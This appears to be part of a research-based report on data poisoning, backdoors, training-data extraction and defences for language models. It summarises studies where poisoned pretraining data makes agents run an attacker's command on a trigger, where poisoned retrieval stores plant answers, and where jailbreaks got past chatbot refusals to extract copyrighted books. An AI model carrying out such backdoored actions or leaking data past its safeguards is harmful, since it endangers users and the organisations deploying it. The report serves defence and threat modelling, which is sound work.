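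They also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly persisted at 0.001% of the data, which is about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, whose attack worked with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The comparison is rough because the documents had different formats, but it suggests that teaching a model this simple behaviour takes roughly a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens.

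Results for backdoors planted during fine-tuning conflict. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, describes work in which such backdoors resisted further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples, especially in the largest models. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO on clean data deactivated a harmful backdoor in models of three sizes, after it had been planted by poisoning about 22 of 4,500 refusal examples (0.5%). A company that receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier and then trains it on its own trusted preference data may therefore remove a backdoor, but an attacker who can also alter that data could prevent its removal.

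### Harmful actions and larger models

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then put each through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to make an agent that works by typing commands.

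The experiments compared two kinds of trigger, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it and a type of ordinary file path that could appear in a user's own request. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the agent issues the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

| Model size | Success with an ordinary path | Success with a rare string |
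|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary-path trigger worked equally well with paths that hadn't appeared in the poison. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models. Poisoned documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose usually worked better than those that imitated an agent's conversations. This makes defence harder, because imitation conversations are easier to recognise.

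Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on the 4-billion model, using only the rare string. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of tasks. With twenty times that share it succeeded on 0.8%, so these small figures are mostly noise from single training runs. Still, the 2,500 documents seem to have had some effect, since the agent never issued the command without the trigger. But the 92.7% result took about half a million documents, assuming they were as long as those in the small run, and the researchers didn't test the ordinary path with fewer.

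The 250-document figure therefore doesn't transfer to this attack. The experiment also can't show whether the number of documents required stays constant as datasets grow, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the original study makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft plan in a leading model.

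Larger models aren't more vulnerable to poisoning in every experiment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models so that they would favour one of two competing companies or products. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference for the attacker's choice rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After ordinary fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted in models of up to 7 billion weights, so the two studies may differ because of the fine-tuning or the kind of poison.

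None of these experiments trained a model with more than 13 billion weights from scratch, and today's leading models are far larger. The main pretraining studies also aren't fully independent, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2024, 2025 and agent studies. A large test by a separate group would be valuable.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

A company that suspects a batch of data might fine-tune a test model on that batch alone and look for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this test can fail. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained one person's name. Another copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written in response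 to prompts with other names or none. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned the chosen name and to none of the others.

This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated text. The same pattern also appeared without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 600 old-fashioned bird names, again paired with one person's name. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised the share of the model's answers to that person written in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. When the researchers mixed examples of cheating on tests with clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers under the original instructions rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

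They propose a regression model as a possible explanation, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that the strength of a trait is

trait = a × task + b × trigger

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger. If the trait has strength 1, the model learns only that a + b = 1, where a is the task's contribution to the trait and b is the trigger's. It may attribute the trait to the task, in which case there is no reason to expect the trait when someone mentions the trigger in a different conversation. The clean examples contain the task but not the trigger or the trait, so a must be 0 and b must be 1, and the model learns to attribute the trait to the trigger.

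The effect appeared only when the clean data resembled the poison in task and format and there were enough poisoned examples. Unrelated instructions alone didn't produce it. The company's test in OWASP's separate training area should therefore include both the suspicious batch by itself and the mixture planned for the final model.

### Poisoning a retrieval store

An attacker can poison a retrieval store without interfering with the model's training. The poisoned document has to rank among the closest matches to a question and then cause the model to give the attacker's answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative systems, reports that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question.

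| Where the poison goes | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Pretraining data, Hu and colleagues | 2,500 documents | Harmful command on 1.4% of tasks |
| Adapter training, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 15 to 23 examples | Reliable backdoor |
| Fine-tuning data, *PoisonForge* | 10 examples | Bias in one task |
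| Retrieval store, PoisonedRAG | 5 documents per question | Attacker's answer more than 90% of the time |

The retrieval attack needs the fewest documents to target one question, but the number grows with each question added. At five documents per question, fifty questions would take 250 documents, whereas 250 documents in pretraining planted a trigger that worked after any text. A larger document store offers little protection, because the search program passes on only the few closest passages, whatever the store's size.

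Permissions limit the harm from poisoning more in retrieval than in training. If someone poisons the finance set, a search that checks permissions returns those documents only to Ben and Dev, whereas a model trained on them exposes everyone who uses it to the poison. The company can also remove five bad documents from a store without retraining a model. A poisoned handbook page is more serious because all five employees can retrieve it, so the company should be strictest about who can edit the documents that most people read.

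### Getting past curation

In all the pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it, wait for a crawler to copy it and hope that it survives the developer's filters. Anthropic makes this objection in its own summary, arguing that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

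Graf and colleagues estimated how much of an obstacle this is. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted short poisoned comments into stored copies of the pages. They then ran the programs that extract text and filter it for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The chance of a comment reaching the final data was

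0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of planted comments that survived text extraction, and the third is the share of those that survived the filters. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments, so an attacker who first identified pages with comments would need far fewer. Graf and colleagues consider the volume achievable with automated commenting. Attackers could also buy expired domains or time edits to Wikipedia, which would give each document a better chance of getting into the dataset but could be done in fewer places.

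The reply shows that ordinary curation isn't enough to rule out poisoning, but not that an attack would work from start to finish, because real sites may block automated comments and companies that keep their filters secret may use stricter ones. The route also matters, since none of the poison reached the extracted text when Graf and colleagues simulated advertisements instead of comments.

A real attacker can't retry as easily as the researchers, who could train dozens of models and compare designs. An outsider may wait months for a new model and never learn why the poison failed, though a well-funded attacker could rehearse on open models and datasets. These experiments can't show how many people have the motive and patience for this, or whether anybody has already succeeded.

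### Tests of defences

A detector's usefulness depends on both the share of poisoned documents it catches and the share of clean documents it wrongly flags. In Graf and colleagues' figures, ordinary curation filters removed 94.5% of the extracted pages with poisoned comments, but also 92.8% of such pages with their original comments. The filters were rejecting most pages of this kind, almost regardless of whether the comments were poisoned.

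| Defence | Effect on the poison | Cost or false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curation filters, Graf and colleagues | 94.5% of poisoned pages removed | 92.8% of comparable clean pages removed |
| Removing duplicate documents, Graf and colleagues | No effect on survival | None reported |
| Rewriting documents with a model, Graf and colleagues | Gibberish attack removed, but about two-thirds of false claims kept | None reported |
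| Further clean fine-tuning, *Thought-Transfer* | Attack success fell from 81% to 80% | Maths score fell from 86.0% to 85.8% |
| Two rounds of clean DPO, *Thought-Transfer* | Attack success fell from 60% to 51% | Maths score fell from 63.8% to 51.2% |
| Clean DPO and reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues | Attack success went from 92.0% to 92.7% | None reported |

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning in a model's training examples, so that what the model learned on one kind of task changed its behaviour on another. Further fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened the backdoor. DPO weakened it somewhat more, but the backdoor still worked half the time and the model scored over 12 points lower on the maths test, a trade-off few developers would accept. Souly and colleagues had more success with continued pretraining on clean data, which slowly weakened their language-switching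 backdoor. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but three cases were too few to explain why.

Removing duplicates probably failed because the program compared whole pages, and two different articles aren't duplicates just because the same comment appears under both. Graf and colleagues suggest examining comments separately, which might work better, and comparing copies of a page from different dates.

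An imperfect filter for pretraining data can stop an attacker who has a fixed supply of documents, so Hu and colleagues are too pessimistic in arguing that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because so little is required. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need to submit 25,000 documents to it for 250 to get through. An attacker who tests the poisoned documents against a published filter in advance and changes them until they pass is harder to stop.

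Human review of flagged documents is much more practical for fine-tuning data and retrieval stores than for pretraining data. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. A developer with 260 million web pages would have 260,000 false alarms, too many to investigate individually, but could discard those pages with little loss. The company with 5,000 fine-tuning documents would have about five false alarms, which Ana could read in an afternoon.

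Searching the finished model for triggers is difficult because a defender doesn't know what to look for. Standard tests of Hu and colleagues' agents did not reveal the backdoor. Testing immediately after pretraining would also have missed most of it, because the harmful behaviour emerged only after clean fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent. When the trigger is an ordinary file path, blocking it is also a poor defence, because legitimate requests contain such paths.

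Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what the agent can do. If the company's agent runs in an isolated environment and has no permission to download and run outside programs, it can't carry out this attack even if the model has learned it. Least privilege works even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. But it doesn't protect against a poisoned model that misstates the holiday allowance, because the assistant has permission to answer that question.

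## Experiments on extracting data from models

Extraction lets someone who can only query a model recover text that they have no permission to open. Most experiments on it use published books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the printed text, which outsiders can't do with a company's private files. The results are good evidence of what models can store and how people can extract it, but weaker evidence of how much of a company's own documents a model would leak.

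### Why models memorise

A model can predict most of its training text from general patterns. After training on many company handbooks, for example, it can predict much of a sentence about holiday allowance without storing any one handbook. A model has memorised a passage when it predicts the exact wording far better than general patterns would allow.

Repetition in the training data makes a model more likely to memorize a passage, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Phi 4, whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could still reproduce a few short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations that appear all over the web, from sources such as the King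 James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, had stored most of Coates's book, and the version with 8 billion weights had stored much less. Newer Llama models also typically memorised more than older ones of similar size.

A model can't infer unusual text, such as a password, from general patterns, so it can lower its error on that text only by storing it. But a password that occurs once in the training data has few chances to change the weights. It is hard to predict which effect is stronger, and Cooper and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why models store some passages and not others.

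### How researchers measure it

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether the model reproduces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A single attempt can miss memorised text, because models usually choose each token partly at random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the exact continuation. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ the probability of the correct second token after the first, and so on, then

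p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability of a given continuation without generating any text. Even if the model assigns every token a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

An attacker can try to extract a passage more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

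| Probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the model has at least a 0.1% probability of generating it. To check that this threshold excludes lucky guesses, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one novel, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion.

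The 50-token test suits books better than short secrets. A model that generates each correct token with 90% probability will output a five-token code in full 59% of the time, so a model that has stored a code may be much more likely to reveal it than a long passage. Proving that a model has memorised a secret also takes less text. Eight ordinary words may match by coincidence, but a random password of 16 letters and digits has more than 10²⁸ possible values, so a single match would be convincing.

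An attacker with 1,000 different answers still has to work out which one is genuine. That is difficult for a sentence in a disciplinary letter but easy for a password, because the attacker can try each one. The test also assumes that the attacker already has the text that comes before the secret, which is often realistic in a company. If every warning letter opens with the same standard paragraph, anyone who has seen one letter knows how the others begin.

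### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They repeated the 100-token test every ten characters through each book. Their measure, coverage, is the share of a book that falls within at least one continuation whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The three models in the table were all trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the developer of Llama.

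| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
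| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, coverage of most books was below 2% at the 0.1% threshold.

A model's average extraction rate can be low even if it has memorised a few works completely. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The company with the staff assistant could miss memorised documents if it tested only a random sample. If a model had memorised 10 of its 5,000 fine-tuning documents, a random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 82% of the time, so it would be better to test every personnel file.

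The test supplies genuine text before each continuation, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone can extract the whole book at once. For *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They chose this book because the model had memorised it so thoroughly, and they describe it as an extreme case.

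### From ChatGPT in 2023 to whole books

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't see the weights, and developers train the models to converse and to refuse some requests instead of simply continuing a text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes the first large-scale extraction from such a system. The attack used a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style, after which a small fraction of its output was text copied from the pretraining data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the attack produced training data 150 times as often as normal use did. The longest exact passage had slightly over 4,000 characters, but the attackers couldn't choose which training data the model would output.

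Later researchers tried to extract particular works. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, an altered prompt that gets past a model's refusals. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order.

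| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Longest stretch | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Each figure comes from one run with settings the researchers chose separately for each model, and GPT-4.1's run was cheap because it stopped early, so the figures don't rank the models' safety. The researchers extracted 10% or less of most of the other copyrighted books, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the method failed on every model.

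Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers don't claim that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. The developers have since released newer models, which could leak more because they are larger, or less because their safeguards are better.

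### What a failed extraction shows

The 4% from GPT-4.1 is a poor estimate of what that model had stored. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started again from the beginning of each chapter and repeated the requests it had refused.

How much text can be extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. With 50 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* before each continuation, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of the novel from Llama 3.1 70B. With 800 tokens, they could extract nearly 80% from the same model weights.

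Extraction therefore gives a lower limit on what a model has memorised. A failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work with the effort spent. If the company tests its assistant and finds no personnel data, that result doesn't justify giving Eve access to a model trained on personnel files.

### Fine-tuning as a way to extract older data

A person who can fine-tune a model has another way to extract text from its earlier training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books excluded from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest exact stretch from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels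 alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors, so the models must have stored that text earlier.

The study's best-known result, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less well supported. Liu and colleagues generated 100 answers for each passage and counted every match of five or more words anywhere in the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, so a capable model could recreate short phrases without having memorised them. In 24 of the 243 tests, the reported coverage was 20–51% even though no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its passage.

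Liu and colleagues now report the lengths of the matches, and their figures largely support this objection. When they fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of at least 50 words. Multiplying the two gives about 2.7% of a book. Some books were exceptions. In the GPT-4o tests, matches of that length covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

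Liu and colleagues also compared their results with unrelated books and estimated that the level of chance matches was well below their main figures. Cooper asks for a different check, which is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. He still accepts the long matches as genuine and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorised text. He co-wrote both book extraction studies, so his criticism isn't independent of much of the other evidence.

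Cooper also estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book, for scattered fragments of books that anyone could buy whole for less. This is a good argument against the claim that fine-tuned models could replace bookshops. It is less reassuring for a company, because its personnel files are not for sale and a 30-word fragment can contain an entire secret.

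Permission to fine-tune a model should count as read access to all of its earlier training data. Suppose a company trains a model on personnel files, teaches it to refuse questions about them, and then lets a department fine-tune it for budget reports. The fine-tuning could unintentionally weaken the refusals. Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar effect after fine-tuning on text containing personal information.

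The book experiments don't measure how much leaks from the fine-tuning documents themselves. The company could test this by adding invented employee records with random codes to the fine-tuning data, then comparing the probabilities the model assigns to those codes and to random codes that were left out. If the included codes were far more probable, real passwords and account numbers in the same files would be at risk too. Each invented record should appear about as often as a real one, since extra copies would exaggerate the risk.

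### Membership inference on large models

Membership inference tests whether a known record was in a model's training data. Several studies reported scores of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why these results were unreliable. The studies used documents from before a model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members, so the two groups differed in date as well as membership.

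Ana could easily make the same error at the company if she tested an attack on last year's customer letters, which were in the training data, and this year's, which weren't. If only this year's letters mentioned a new product, a program could tell the two groups apart without using the model. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

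Hayes and colleagues then tested a much stronger attack than the simple loss threshold. A threshold is easily misled, because an ordinary sentence has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. The stronger method trains many reference models, some with the record x and some without it, and compares

Λ = Pr(observed loss | x was in the data) / Pr(observed loss | x was not in the data)

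A high ratio suggests that x was a member. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and generally used 128 of them for each attack. Using 256 improved the score by only 0.2%.

In typical training, where a model sees each document once, the attack did better than guessing. Its best score was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights. It scored only 0.553 on the largest model, but scores did not rise or fall steadily with size. Few attackers could train so many reference models, so these scores are a reasonable upper limit for attacks that use less computing power on similar models, though not necessarily on the far larger models in use today.

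Repeating the training data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. The researchers trained one model with 44 million weights once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, which kept the total amount of training the same.

This matters for fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small dataset several times. The near-perfect membership scores in Jayaraman and colleagues' adapter experiments may be inflated, because the tests compared records from different subject areas. Even so, the company shouldn't assume that weak results for pretraining apply to a model fine-tuned on a few thousand internal documents.

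Individual records can be at risk even when average scores are low. Hayes and colleagues found that examples seen late in training tended to be more exposed. They also found no correlation between the success of membership inference and the success of extraction, so a company that wants to know about both risks has to test for both.

### Removing text before training

Removing duplicates reduces repetition, one of the main causes of memorisation, and requires little beyond the computing needed to compare documents. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is difficult, however. Liu and colleagues searched two large web datasets for the longest passages that their models had reproduced. About 90% of passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. A program that removes only exact copies would therefore leave many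 repeated passages in the data.

Comparing whole files could miss Ben's budget table, as it could miss poisoned comments, because the table might appear in 12 otherwise different reports. Comparing paragraphs would catch the table, but could also remove standard wording the assistant is supposed to learn.

A developer can also remove personal data before training, for example by using a program to replace names, addresses and account numbers with neutral labels. This protects the details that the program finds, but a letter about "the only night supervisor in the Leeds office" still identifies someone. Removing the data also makes the model less useful to Chloe, who may need to ask about a particular employee. A retrieval system can supply those details after checking her permissions, so the company loses less by leaving them out of training.

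Passwords are the easiest case, because an assistant never needs them. A company should remove them from its documents and change any that it finds, since a scanner may miss copies elsewhere. The quotations in Phi 4 illustrate that other text can also remain in copies, so leaving out one document doesn't help if its contents are in others.

### Private training and unlearning

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect training, and its guarantee doesn't depend on finding every secret first. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion weights that was trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. At its release it was the largest openly available language model with fully private training, but it is much smaller than one of the Gemma 2 models that Cooper and colleagues tested, which has 27 billion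 weights.

*VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning can create "a false sense of security", because it protects the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. The company may still find this protection useful, since its secrets are in the fine-tuning documents. The protection would be much weaker, though, for a secret repeated in many files.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it, but the model may only stop outputting data it still stores. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-405B, though they studied ordinary assistant training, not unlearning. On their measure, coverage of the test books reached 92% in the original model, with exact stretches of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after assistant training, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami. Counting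 five-word matches inflates these percentages, but the recovery is large enough to be a serious warning about unlearning.

A company that pays for unlearning should therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless text and repeat the extraction tests. Retraining without the deleted documents is more reliable. It is also much cheaper if the company has trained a separate adapter on each set of documents, because it can then replace one adapter, such as the one for finance, without retraining the shared model.

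### Blocking the output

A developer can leave memorised text in the model and try to stop it from reaching the user. Google's filter for Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer when the model began to recite a book. It blocked passages from several titles in Liu and colleagues' tests, but Ahmed and colleagues still extracted most of *Harry Potter* after adjusting their requests. Refusals by the model itself can at least make extraction harder. For that book, GPT-4.1 required 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then stopped after one chapter.

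A filter that blocks exact matches can still let through a paraphrase that reveals a confidential fact. The filter also needs something to compare the output with. If the company gives it a searchable copy of the personnel files, that copy needs the same access controls as the originals. Storing hashes of short passages instead would expose less, but someone could still test guesses against them.

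The filter must also check who is asking. Chloe is allowed to see a sentence from a personnel file, but Eve isn't, so using the same rule for both would either block Chloe's legitimate work or show Eve the sentence.

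## Tests of sensitive and inappropriate outputs

Some outputs are unacceptable no matter who asks for them. For example, no job in the company would entitle an employee to a sexualised image of a colleague. A threat model should list four types of output separately because they harm different people and call for different controls.

| Type of output | Example | Who suffers | Does it take an attacker? | Does it matter who is asking? |
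|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts about people | Ana learns about a colleague's illness | The colleague | No, an innocent question can be enough | Yes, Chloe may need the fact for her work |
| A company's restricted material | A customer receives next year's prices | The company, and sometimes its partners | No | Yes |
| Content illegal or abusive in itself | A sexualised image of a real person | The person shown | Usually a user asks for it, though a model can insult someone unprompted | Hardly ever |
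| Dangerous technical information | Detailed help with making a toxin | The public | Not for the output, but usually for the harm | Yes, a vaccine researcher may need some of it |

An assistant can harm someone with a claim that appears in no document, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose Eve asks why Ben is away every Tuesday morning. The assistant might combine his shared calendar with a hospital's address in an email she is allowed to read, and tell her that he is having treatment. Or it might find nothing relevant and write that he is under investigation, because that is a plausible way to finish the sentence.

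Every permission check would pass in both cases. A test for memorised text would find nothing, because the model never stored the claim. Removing the personnel set from training wouldn't prevent the claim either. The company could test the assistant by asking it about staff who have agreed to take part, then checking whether a document supports each personal claim. This would catch invented claims, but correct inferences need a separate rule, such as declining questions about a colleague's health unless the user can open a document that answers them.

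### Four points of control

A developer can remove data before training, train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who may use the system. Removing data has the most lasting effect, since someone who downloads the model can't switch it off. But if the developer removes too much, adding it back requires more training.

Training a model to refuse costs little but, as with permissions, relies on the model refusing the right requests. A filter is a separate program, so the developer can update it without retraining the model, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the filter out. Limiting who can use a model works best when a small group has a legitimate need for outputs that would be risky to give everyone, such as answers about dangerous viruses.

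### Removing hazardous biology before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data removal on biology related to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them.
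2. A small classifier reads the other documents and decides which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage of training on more specialised material. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced that share to 4.96%. It classified almost half of the documents the blocklist caught in that stage as acceptable, which suggests that the strict version also removed a lot of ordinary biology.

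To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

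The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal activity. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of weapons-related biology.

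Each of these fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing costs wouldn't stop a determined group. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous data would probably be harder to obtain. This obstacle offers less protection against a specialist who already has the data.

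The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on the public test. Their results therefore can't show whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the biology that remained.

### When the information comes back in the input

A model can still use information filtered from its training data if someone includes that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

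O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little danger in such cases, because a person who can search for the information could read it directly. That is fair for single facts, but they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The test therefore measured reading comprehension, not whether a model could combine 50 papers into a plan that a novice could follow. The model might add much more danger in that case.

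Developers can also use this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider of a hosted model could leave hazardous knowledge out of training and keep it in a database that only trusted users can search. As with any retrieval store, the provider could change who has access without retraining the model.

### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. They used a language model to write example questions and answers from the list, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the score gets too high.

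The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. Some testers did extract harmful information. The early version also refused far more requests than later ones.

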